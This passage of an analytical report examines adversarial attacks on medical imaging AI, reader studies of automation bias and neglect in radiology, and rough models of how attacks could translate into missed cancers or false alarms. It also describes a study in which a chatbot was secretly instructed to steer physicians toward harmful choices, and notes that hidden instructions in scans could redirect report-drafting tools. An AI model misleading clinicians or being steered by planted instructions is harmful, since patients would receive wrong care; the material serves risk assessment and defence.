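Ordinary faults can damage images without an attacker. A patient may move, a scanner may drift out of calibration, or a system may compress the image too heavily. Forghani notes that AI used to reconstruct images inside the scanner can also add or remove artefacts.

Gabriel and Yusuf argue that differences in scanner calibration, JPEG compression and network transmission change images about as much as their weakest attack (ε = 0.021), so clinical AI may already be in its "adversarial danger zone". They did not test any of these changes.

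A simple model shows why similar size doesn't imply similar damage. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The image is 224 pixels square, so it has n = 50,176 pixels, and all the weights have the same size, g, though some are positive and some negative. Now change every pixel by ε, either up or down. If A is the number of changes that push the score the wrong way and B is the number that push it the right way, the score moves by

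Δ = ε · g · (A − B)

Here g is the size of each weight. A − B is typically about 224 for random noise and 50,176 for the attack.

If a fault pushes 51% of the pixels the wrong way, A − B is about 1,004, and the score moves 4.5 times as far as with typical random noise. At 60%, it moves 45 times as far as with that noise, which is a fifth as far as the attack moves it. If all the weights were positive, brightening the whole image would raise the score exactly as much as an attack designed to raise it.

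Gabriel and Yusuf could therefore be right about some faults, but the size of the change isn't evidence that they are. The damage depends on how closely the fault's pattern matches what the network is sensitive to, and researchers have to test that for each fault.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* offers a definition for such tests. Worst-case robustness concerns the single most damaging change, δ, within a size limit γ. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the model is still right after a change drawn at random:

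R(x, γ) = Pr( f(x + δ) = y ), where the size of δ is at most γ

Here f is the model, x is the image and y is the correct answer. Even if R is 99.9% for a scan, an attacker needs only one change from the remaining 0.1% to cause an error. R also depends on which faults researchers include and how likely they assume each one is, so it predicts performance in a clinic only if those choices match the clinic's images.

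The study then tested networks on simulated faults. ResNet-18, a common image network, classified 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly. Its score fell to 77.03% with changes in colour saturation, 66.03% when the images were out of focus, and 40.20% with motion blur. ResNet-50, which was more accurate on unaltered images, scored only 40.74% with motion blur. These losses are as large as those caused by many attacks. But the images showed bowel tissue under a microscope, so the figures may not apply to X-rays.

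### What blur does to mammograms

Better evidence comes from a radiology study, *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022), in which ten radiologists read 720 mammography exams and judged whether each breast contained cancer. The team had blurred each exam at one of nine levels, chosen at random, from none to severe. Five separately trained networks of the same design judged the same exams at every level.

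The effect of blur depended on the type of cancer. Blur made the networks worse at recognising soft tissue lesions, such as masses, but had almost no effect on the radiologists. It made both worse at recognising microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. Combining the two types hid this difference, because the radiologists and the networks then appeared about equally sensitive to blur in Makino and colleagues' analysis.

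The team also had seven radiologists mark the most suspicious areas in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring only the area outside those marks harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks were relying on fine detail in places the radiologists had not marked. Training new networks on blurred images largely solved the problem for soft tissue lesions but helped only slightly with microcalcifications.

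The study included only about 30 soft tissue cancers. Each radiologist saw each exam at only one level of blur, so Makino and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the missing readings. They used artificial blur because it removes a known kind of detail, although they expect real motion blur to have similar effects.

If the results hold in practice, a radiologist reading without AI is a good safeguard when a mass is blurred, because the radiologist can still see it. The safeguard is weaker for blurred microcalcifications, since the software and the radiologist may both miss them.

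Blur may also explain the oddest result in Gabriel and Yusuf's paper, in which smoothing the attacked X-rays left the model doing little better than guessing. To find the cause, one would need all four of these figures:

| | Not smoothed | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered X-rays | 89.3% | Not reported |
| Attacked X-rays | 61.3% | 34.7% |

Gabriel and Yusuf conclude that smoothing destroys details the network needs. If so, the missing figure, for smoothing alone, should also be close to 33%. A slightly blurred X-ray would then make their model fail even without an attack, which would be a bigger problem for a clinic than the attack. If the missing figure is close to 89%, smoothing is harmless by itself and the collapse came from combining it with the attack.

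In the experiments on mammograms and bowel tissue, blur alone harmed networks that had not trained on blurred images, which makes the first explanation more likely. Still, a fall to the level of guessing is surprising for such mild smoothing. Even motion blur left ResNet-18 with 40% accuracy on nine classes, where guessing would give about 11%. A programming mistake could also explain the fall. The filter that Gabriel and Yusuf used blurs along every dimension of the data unless the user limits it, so if they gave it several X-rays at once, it would also have mixed different patients' images. Their code is public, so anyone could fill the empty cell by smoothing the 150 unaltered X-rays.

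None of these studies counted how often a hospital's images are poor enough to cause errors. But ordinary faults could cause more errors than attacks without being very common. Suppose that one X-ray in 100 is blurred enough to raise the software's error rate by 20 percentage points, and that one in 10,000 carries an attack that always works. In a million X-rays, blur would cause 2,000 extra wrong outputs and attacks would cause 100. To cause as many as the blur, attackers would have to alter one X-ray in 500, which is more than 4,000 of England's AI-supported chest X-rays a year.

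These rates are invented, but a hospital could replace the first one with its own. Radiographers already reject and retake poor images, so a department could count the blurred ones that remain and run its software on them. It could not count unnoticed attacks this way.

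## Whether radiologists follow AI when it is wrong

In most radiology departments, a blurred or altered scan that causes a software error endangers the patient only if a radiologist accepts the wrong output. Experiments on whether radiologists do this use ordinary, unaltered scans. Researchers either invent wrong AI advice or choose scans that real software misread, then observe how radiologists respond. These experiments therefore measure F, the step that attack benchmarks leave out, for wrong outputs of any origin.

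A radiologist who makes the same mistake as the AI has not necessarily followed it, because some would have missed the tumour anyway. Let u be the share of these scans that radiologists get wrong when working alone, and w the share they get wrong when they see the wrong advice. If the advice never turns a wrong reading into a right one, the share of correct readings that it spoils is

(w − u) / (1 − u)

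To find u, radiologists have to read the same scans without AI. The best-known experiment did not include that comparison.

### Advice that researchers invented

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. They gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, where higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. The suggested category was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the readers a reason to trust the suggestions, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

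| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the most experienced group of radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average. Thomas Dratsch told RSNA it was surprising that the AI's suggestions affected even this group. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to adopt a suggestion that was too high.

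Diagnostic Imaging reported that the team did not compare these results with reading without AI, so u is unknown. The 12 mammograms might have been harder than the rest. But if the wrong suggestions made no difference to the inexperienced readers, those readers would have got only about a fifth of these mammograms right on their own, which is hard to believe. A wrong category also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Mistaking a normal breast for one with a harmless finding changes nothing for the patient, but moving a suspicious lump down a category could cancel a biopsy.

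Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured u. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they thought they were testing different AI programs, but one of the researchers had written all the results. The results were the same each time and included 12 errors: four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy chests labelled abnormal.

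The team sometimes told the radiologists that the AI result would stay in the patient's file and sometimes that it would not. In the last session, they drew a box around the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal".

| | Missed, of the 4 cancers labelled normal | Sent for CT, of the 8 healthy chests labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
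| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

By the formula above, the wrong "normal" labels made 18% to 31% of otherwise correct readings wrong, compared with 60% to 71% for the wrong "abnormal" labels.

The four cancers were easy to see, since radiologists working alone almost never missed them. An attack also makes software fail on tumours that any radiologist would normally find, so this is closer to the situation after an attack than most of the other experiments. The numbers are very small, however. Six radiologists took part and the team excluded one who had guessed that the study was about the readers' behaviour, which left 20 readings of missed cancers per session. (All six are also co-authors of the paper, although the team explained the deception to them only at the end.)

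Radiologists accepted slightly fewer false alarms when they thought the AI result would not stay in the file. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that people are reluctant to disagree with AI on the record, which also bears on liability. Radiologists also missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, which is odd because no box appeared on the cancers that the AI had labelled normal. Perhaps the boxes saved effort on other X-rays and left more attention for these. But that session always came last, when the readers had already seen every X-ray three times, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

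Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. In *Do as AI say*, physicians received advice on chest X-rays that human experts had written, some of it labelled as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made their diagnoses worse whichever label it had, even though the radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower.

### Mistakes by real software

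Two experiments used real mistakes by commercial products. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine readers to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels. Ten of the scans contained at least one false alarm by the software. Each reader assessed every scan once with the software and once without. When they had the software, they looked at its marks first. The table shows how often readers rated the falsely marked artery "certainly" free of an aneurysm.

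| Readers | Without AI | With the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

For these findings, the inexperienced readers recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the software and 9 without. The very experienced readers, of whom there were only three, were apparently unaffected, unlike those in the mammogram experiment. The software also helped the inexperienced readers find all of the aneurysms, up from 69% without it.

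Kim and colleagues chose scans with false alarms, so they did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. In their comments, many readers assumed that a commercial product must be tuned to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. All three groups also read faster with the software, by 24% on average. Both the faster reading and the lack of concern about missed aneurysms would help an attacker who wanted to hide one.

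In the second experiment, the median sensitivity of ten mammogram readers fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers the AI had missed. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) report in *Automation bias in action* that the readers worked for England's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience, so inexperience with mammograms was not the cause. Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without on the missed cancers. The researchers conclude that people searched less when the AI marked nothing in the right place. But this 6% drop looks small beside the fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was not cancer.

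In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI's marks are right, but if an attack has removed the mark from a tumour, the tumour is in the part of the breast that gets less attention.

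Readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues became better at dismissing the AI's false alarms, which seems to contradict the two studies in which false alarms misled people. The way the AI displayed its results may explain this. It marked every area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, so many "false alarms" may have been quite mild. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram with marks scoring 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read the mammogram without the AI, but only two did after seeing the marks. A score of 35 could easily reassure a reader who was already worried. Bernstein's sham AI, by contrast, labelled each X-ray "abnormal" or "normal". An attack that raised a healthy scan's score to 99 would probably influence readers more like Bernstein's "abnormal" label.

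How easily a radiologist can reject a false alarm also depends on what the software marked. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large harmless calcium deposits and 46% on small ones, but only 21% (9 of 42) on benign masses. A hospital could therefore have a good record of rejecting false alarms mainly because most are easy to reject.

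### Reading first, and heatmaps

Showing the AI's answer only after a radiologist has reached a conclusion might keep it from biasing the radiologist's judgement. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested this in 2026 with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms, AuntMinnieEurope reports. They secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one BI-RADS-like category. In half of these cases, the radiologist saw the recommendation first. In the other half, the radiologist read the mammogram first and could then change the decision. In a later session, the AI also showed a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that most influenced its output.

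| Wrong advice prevailed | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw the AI first | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Radiologist read first | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The reading order made almost no difference. The second row is more worrying because it counts cases in which radiologists had already reached the right answer and then abandoned it. An independent first reading is therefore less of a safeguard than it sounds, at least if the radiologist can change it freely. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* nevertheless calls reading first the "cheapest available protection". That may be true if radiologists must also record their first impression and explain any change, which the study recommends but did not test.

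Heatmaps seem to have reduced how often radiologists followed wrong advice, but by less than the raw fall from 36.1% to 17.8%. After adjusting for other factors, the team reports that heatmaps multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by 0.56 when the AI came first. Applying this to the 36.1% rate gives about 24%. The heatmap session also came last, when the radiologists had already seen each mammogram twice, so practice may account for some of the benefit.

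This result is also hard to apply to attacks because the heatmaps may have given radiologists a clue that the AI was wrong. The team changed the AI's recommendations, but AuntMinnieEurope does not mention any change to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps still showed what the original model had responded to, some would not have matched the false recommendations. When someone attacks the scan itself, the software calculates both the output and the heatmap from the altered image, so the two may well agree.

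Other evidence on explanations is less encouraging. In an online experiment published in 2024, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, looked at eight chest X-rays and then received simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. The advice came with either a box around the suspicious area or a typical example of the disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the box made more correct diagnoses (92.8% against 85.3%). When it was wrong, accuracy was only 23.6% with the box and 26.1% with the example, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who saw the box also accepted advice with less checking, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it does not directly contradict the Milan result, but it suggests that pointing to a spot can make bad advice more persuasive. Pesapane's article gives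 the same warning about heatmaps.

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations of AI output affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Hospitals therefore have little reason to expect explanations such as heatmaps to stop radiologists from following AI when it is wrong.

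### Radiologists who trust AI too little

The largest experiment suggests that radiologists generally give AI too little weight, although the evidence so far makes them seem too willing to believe it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The predictions were the unaltered output of a real AI, which was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when judged against the combined opinion of five experts. Seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, but seeing the clinical history did.

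They didn't ignore the AI, because their estimates moved towards its predictions. They moved too little, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. A simple formula shows what this means. Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives certain odds that the patient has a disease, and the AI's output is L times as likely for an ill patient as for a healthy one. If the two sources of information are independent, the radiologist should multiply the odds by L. Someone who gives the AI a different weight, a, arrives at

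new odds = own odds × Lᵃ

A weight of 1 is correct, a lower weight is automation neglect and a higher one is automation bias.

Automation neglect is a disadvantage when the AI is right, but it protects against the AI's mistakes. Suppose an attacked AI reports with great confidence that a scan is normal, and the radiologist judges this output to be 1,000 times as likely for a healthy patient as for an ill one, so L is 1/1,000. These figures and the half weight below are invented.

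| Tumour | Radiologist's estimate alone | With the AI at half weight | With the AI at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 90% | 22% | 0.9% |
| Faint | 20% | 0.8% | 0.025% |

A radiologist who gave the AI half weight would still investigate the obvious tumour, because a 22% chance of cancer is too high to ignore. One who trusted the AI fully might send the patient home. Both would probably send the patient with the faint tumour home, although a radiologist working without the AI would have ordered another test. Scepticism about the AI therefore helps most with the tumours that are hardest to miss.

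The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own impression as independent, though both come largely from the same X-ray. An ambiguous shadow that misleads the radiologist may also mislead the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. This helps explain how radiologists can give AI too little weight in general and still make worse diagnoses because of it. In the experiment, the predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident but made them worse when it was uncertain. It therefore makes sense for radiologists to rely on the AI's confident predictions in ordinary use, but under attack the software can be extremely confident and wrong.

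Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from the same 227 radiologists, counting an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, again a very small difference. Less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar confidence errors. Radiologists whose confidence matched their performance also gained more than others with similar accuracy, presumably because they knew better when they needed help. Martin did not separate cases in which the AI was wrong, so it is unknown whether these radiologists would also resist bad advice better.

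RSNA (2025) quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, as describing radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence". Findings of distrust and dependence are compatible, because the experiments with wrong advice count only the cases in which trust does damage. The readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study might also have given good advice too little weight on a different set of mammograms. An estimate of F should come from the experiments with wrong advice, but the larger study is a reason not to assume that radiologists always accept the software's advice.

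### Lung clots in working hospitals

Radiologists may behave differently with real patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 CT scans for suspected blood clots in the lung, read by 389 radiologists at an American hospital system. The hospital system introduced an AI tool at eight sites between 2019 and 2022, and slightly more than half of the scans were taken after the tool was introduced. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan up the queue and shows an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area.

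Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate was roughly stable. About 5% of patients died within 30 days, and this rate hardly changed after the AI was introduced. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary use, but the AI and the radiologist disagreed on only about 3% of scans, so even serious harm from wrong outputs might not show up in the overall death rate.

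Radiologists could reach 97% agreement with an AI without deferring to it, or even seeing its results. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 100 have a clot. The AI finds 88 of the clots and raises 18 false alarms, so it calls the other 894 scans negative, including 12 with a clot. A radiologist who never sees the AI's results finds 90% of clots and correctly clears 98% of healthy scans. If the radiologist's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the radiologist agrees with 96.8% of the AI's negative results and misses about one of the 12 clots that the AI missed.

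If the radiologist defers to the AI on those 12 scans and misses every one, agreement rises only to 98.0%. It would rise almost as much, to 97.8%, if the radiologist stayed independent but correctly cleared 99% of healthy scans instead of 98%. So we can't tell from the agreement rate whether radiologists are catching the AI's misses, which is what matters most if an attacker hides disease.

The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% is also ambiguous. In this example the AI flags 106 scans, 88 with a real clot and 18 without. Rejecting 30% means rejecting 32 scans, at least 14 of which show a real clot, since only 18 are false alarms. Rejecting 12% means rejecting 13. If all 13 are false alarms, the radiologists have learned to recognise real clots and now accept only five false alarms. If ten of the 13 show real clots, they now accept 15 false alarms, which looks much more like deference.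 To tell which happened, someone would have to establish which flagged scans really showed a clot, for example by having experts reread a sample without seeing the AI's results.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at patients who were scanned again within 30 days after a radiologist had rejected the AI's positive result. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in 30.8% of these patients, and neither found one in 65.4%. Some of the rejections may have been mistakes, although a new clot can also form within a month. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 26 patients, and people who need a second scan so soon are not typical.

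Radiologists differed widely, so a single value of F probably doesn't fit them all. Some rejected half of the positive results and others almost none. The most sceptical 5% rejected at least about 65% in the first year, 30% in the second and about 50% in the fifth, so some radiologists may have deferred to the AI more for a while and then less. Years of experience made no clear difference. Agreement also didn't rise steadily with how often radiologists looked at the AI's evidence. Those who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the positive results, while those who did so for 8% or 45% of alerts agreed with 81%. The 8% group may have ignored the AI, and the 45% group may have checked it closely enough to find mistakes.

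### An AI that tries to mislead

Unlike these studies, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI with instructions to do harm. The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive treatment of brain injuries and similar emergencies. They made diagnostic and treatment decisions about anonymised cases with the help of a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to steer the physicians towards the correct option in some cases and a harmful one in others.

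The physicians made harmful decisions 49% of the time with the hostile version and 2% with the helpful one. Correct decisions fell from 83% with the helpful version to 25% with the hostile one. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected it was steering them. Experience did not clearly protect physicians from the hostile version's influence.

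The study by Barrit and colleagues is the best evidence that doctors can fail to notice deliberately bad advice, and its 225 participants make it far more robust than the reader studies. But it applies only partly to attacks on image classifiers. A chatbot can give reasons, answer objections and build on earlier decisions, while a classifier produces a score and perhaps a coloured patch. A radiologist can check that score against the scan, whereas doctors choosing a treatment often have nothing so direct to check the advice against. The study also used a helpful chatbot as the comparison, so the 47-point difference includes the loss of good advice as well as the effect of bad advice. Separating the two would have required a group without AI.

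The result applies more directly to newer radiology software that drafts reports or answers questions. An instruction hidden in a scan could in principle make such a tool behave like the hostile chatbot, although most demonstrations so far have produced a single false description rather than a sustained attempt to persuade.

### From a planted error to an attacked scan

The reader studies each had only five to 27 readers, far more disease than in screening, and no patient who could be hurt. It is unclear whether these weaknesses make the results too high or too low.

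The AI was wrong much more often than a product in use should be. It erred on 13% of the X-rays in Bernstein's experiment and on 30% of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's. Readers who noticed this many errors would probably trust the AI less, so hospital radiologists, who should see fewer errors, might follow one more readily. The high rate of cancer in Bernstein's experiment has a similar effect. Half of the patients had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 women in a screening programme, and people who rarely find anything tend to look less hard.

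Other differences suggest that radiologists would follow wrong AI less often in practice than in these studies. A radiologist with a real patient has a stronger reason to be careful. Bernstein's readers had only a frontal X-ray and no history, while a hospital radiologist may also have a side view, earlier scans and a note that the patient has been coughing up blood. That information makes it easier to overrule the AI when it wrongly calls an X-ray normal. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* is right that Dratsch's percentages cannot be applied directly to practice, and neither can the other studies' results.

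The kind of tumour the software misses probably matters more than any of this. Without an attack, real software mostly misses difficult tumours. In the study by Taib and colleagues, for example, readers working alone also missed many of the tumours that the software missed. An attack can make software miss any tumour, including large ones. The nearest evidence on large tumours comes from four easily visible cancers in Bernstein's study, which radiologists missed 21% to 33% of the time after reading the word "normal". Radiologists would presumably miss a tumour that fills a third of the lung less often, but no one has tested a range of sizes.

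An attacker who altered only a few scans a month to stay hidden would also leave radiologists' trust in the software intact. Hall quotes Paola Clauser's warning that even experienced radiologists who are used to good AI may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. An occasional attack would be harder to spot. At the hospitals with the lung-clot tool, radiologists would probably have been more likely to accept false alarms caused by such an attack in the second year than in the first. By then they were accepting 88% of positive results, and they would have extended that trust to false ones whether or not the AI had earned it.

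## Whether a wrong reading injures the patient

A radiologist who accepts the software's mistake signs a wrong report, but the patient may still escape injury. A colleague may disagree with the report, the treating doctor may not believe it, or a later scan may show a missed tumour while it is still easy to treat. Two probabilities in the chain from altered scan to injury account for these possibilities. M is the chance that every later check misses the mistake, and I is the chance that the mistake then hurts the patient. Nobody has measured either one for attacked scans, so any estimate has to rely on data from ordinary medicine.

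### Who can still catch the mistake

Many hospitals have a second person check the report. At University Medicine Greifswald in Germany, a trainee radiologist reports each chest X-ray and a senior radiologist approves the report (Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues, *Navigating the Spectrum*, 2024). Double reading, the norm in European breast screening, finds more small cancers than single reading, according to *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). That paper reports a trial in 31,057 women that tested whether one reader using software could match two readers.

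AI can remove human readers from the process as well as mislead them. *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (ISRCTN, 2025) is the registry entry for EDITH, a large British trial that compares two ways of using AI in breast screening with ordinary double reading. On some clinic days, the AI reads the mammogram after a human expert. An attack that hides a tumour from the AI cannot stop that expert from flagging it, and the disagreement then goes to a third expert or a panel. On other days, the AI reads first. If it rates a mammogram low-risk, one human reads it instead of two, and that reader knows the rating. An attack that lowers the rating to low-risk would therefore remove one reader and falsely reassure the other.

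Readers may find it easier to overrule AI than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when the wrong first opinion came from AI rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

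Earlier scans also help. *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists* notes that digital workstations let a radiologist open a woman's previous mammograms beside the new one. A lump that was not there three years ago is hard to dismiss. Faint adversarial noise does not interfere with this comparison, but the radiologist usually makes it during the same reading that the AI has already influenced, so it isn't really a separate check.

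The treating doctor is more independent of the software, because some of what this doctor knows doesn't come from it. A patient who is fighting for breath and has no breath sounds on one side probably has a collapsed lung, regardless of the report. Even a second X-ray view can help. The software at Greifswald used only the frontal image, so it tended to miss spinal fractures and small amounts of fluid that radiologists could see from the side. A woman at a routine screening appointment lacks this protection, because she feels well and no doctor examines her if the report is normal.

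### How long the mistake lasts

Some conditions leave very little time for a correction. Air trapped under pressure in the chest, bleeding in the brain, a torn aorta or a large clot in the lung can each kill within hours. Let h be the share of untreated patients who suffer serious harm in each hour, and T the number of hours by which the mistake delays treatment. For short delays,

extra harm ≈ h × T

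Suppose, hypothetically, that h is 1% per hour and an attack on worklist software leaves a scan in the queue for six extra hours. Six in every 100 such patients would suffer serious harm, or one in 200 if a doctor at the bedside recognised the problem after half an hour. An attack on software that only sorts the queue could therefore be among the most harmful for these patients, even though that software has the most limited role in the department.

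There is little evidence on how often a wrong reading would injure the patient. The death rate barely changed at the American hospitals with the lung-clot tool, but this is only weak evidence that the tool's output rarely affected whether patients survived.

Breast cancer is much slower. In Britain a missed tumour may wait three years for the next screening round, unless the woman finds a lump first. Some official figures give a rough idea of what the delay costs. British programmes screen about 2.1 million women a year and prevent about 1,300 deaths, and fewer than 1% of mammograms show signs of cancer, according to the University of Cambridge figures that Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. Screening therefore finds at most about 21,000 cancers a year, and

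1,300 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 0.06

or one death prevented for every 16 cancers found. The other 15 women would mostly have survived anyway, or will die of the cancer despite early treatment. The true ratio could be higher, since 21,000 is an upper limit. But a woman whose cancer goes unseen in one round loses only part of the benefit of screening, because the next round may still find it in time.

### What a false alarm costs

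Further tests usually correct a false alarm. In one large American study of mammography, 4.1% of positive mammograms led to a diagnosis of cancer, and further imaging and biopsies cleared the other 96%. These tests work extremely well at getting the final diagnosis right, but they are also what harms the patient. According to EDITH's registry entry, women recalled for more tests may feel anxious and some will receive extra radiation, although the added risk from radiation is "extremely small". A needle biopsy hurts and sometimes causes bleeding, and a lung biopsy can cause more serious harm.

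Radiologists can spare patients most of this if they reject the alarm before anyone acts on it. At Greifswald, Kromrey and colleagues ran commercial software on the chest X-rays of 1,506 patients and had two chest specialists settle every disagreement with the original report. The specialists could see the software's findings but threw out most of them:

| | Flagged by the software | Rejected by the specialists |
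|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | about 248 | 173 (70%) |
| Fractures | about 272 | 189 (69%) |
| Pneumonia | about 422 | 256 (61%) |

That is much more resistance than the readers in Bernstein's experiment showed. But the specialists reviewed these findings afterward, with no patient waiting, and only because another radiologist had already disagreed with the software. A doctor working alone on a night shift would have neither advantage.

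Some software sorts mammograms into risk bands. In a study described by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the "intermediate" band produced 7,365 false positives and the "elevated" band 3,625. The researchers warned that recall rates would rise markedly if radiologists felt obliged to recall every woman in the intermediate band. An attacker might therefore be able to overwhelm a clinic by making healthy breasts look mildly suspicious to the software, without making them look cancerous.

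### How many cancers an attack would hide

The effect of an attack on missed cancers depends on how much readers respond to the software's marks. In a hypothetical group of 600 women with breast cancer, the AI normally marks 540 of the cancers (90%). An attack reduces this to 180 (30%), so 360 outputs change from right to wrong.

Suppose readers catch 90% of the cancers that the AI marks. Suppose also that, as in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, they catch 39% of the cancers it leaves unmarked when they can see its output and 71% when they can't.

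| | Missed, no attack | Missed, attack | Extra missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the scans | 60 | 420 | 360 |
| Readers catch 39% of unmarked cancers | 91 | 274 | 184 |
| Readers catch 71% of unmarked cancers | 71 | 140 | 68 |

Rounding accounts for differences of one. The AI working alone misses the fewest cancers before the attack, because readers dismiss one marked cancer in ten, but it misses by far the most under attack.

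A short derivation gives the general rule. Let N be the number of cancers, s the AI's sensitivity, a the readers' sensitivity on cancers the AI marks, and b their sensitivity on cancers it doesn't. The readers find

N·s·a + N·(1 − s)·b = N·b + N·s·(a − b)

An attack that lowers s from s₀ to s₁ changes only the last term, so

extra misses = N·(s₀ − s₁)·(a − b)

The extra misses equal the number of flipped outputs multiplied by a − b, the gap between the readers' two sensitivities. Here that is 360 × (0.90 − 0.39) ≈ 184, or 360 × (0.90 − 0.71) ≈ 68. When the AI works alone, a is 1 and b is 0, so all 360 flipped outputs become missed cancers. If readers ignored the marks, a and b would be equal for any given cancer and the attack would cause no extra misses. An attack benchmark can measure s₀ − s₁, but measuring a − b requires an experiment with human readers.

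The figures above are for an attack on every scan. If an attacker alters a random 1% of scans, the extra misses fall to 3.6, 1.8 and 0.7. An attacker who picked out women with cancer would cause more misses by altering the same number of scans.

The 184 additional missed cancers can also be split in two, because readers detected 71% of cancers without AI. The fall from 90% to 71% accounts for 68 cancers that readers in a hospital without AI would also have missed, so the attack only removed the software's help. The further fall from 71% to 39% accounts for another 115, and these women would have been better off in a hospital without the software.

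At one death for every 16 missed cancers, 184 misses would mean about 11 deaths. If 1% of scans were attacked, there would be about one such death for every 5,200 women with breast cancer who came for screening. This very rough estimate suggests that a 60-point drop in benchmark accuracy can have a much smaller effect on patients.

### Why the real loss may be smaller

The 39% and 71% come from atypical cancers that commercial software missed without any attack. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes a Korean study in which AI missed 14% of 1,097 invasive cancers. Those it missed were more often small, low-grade, in dense tissue or in unusual parts of the breast. Radiologists had also missed about a third of them, close to the 29% that Taib's readers missed when working alone.

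An attack can also hide obvious tumours from the AI. Readers should find more of these on their own, so b would be higher and fewer of the 360 flipped outputs would become missed cancers. The four easily visible lung cancers in Bernstein's experiment allow a rough check. Radiologists caught 97% of them without AI and 67% to 79% when the AI labelled the X-ray normal. If radiologists also catch 97% of the cancers that the AI marks, the gap is 18 to 30 percentage points, and the 360 flipped outputs lead to 65 to 109 extra missed cancers. The true number for mammograms could lie outside that range because the experiment was very small and used chest X-rays.

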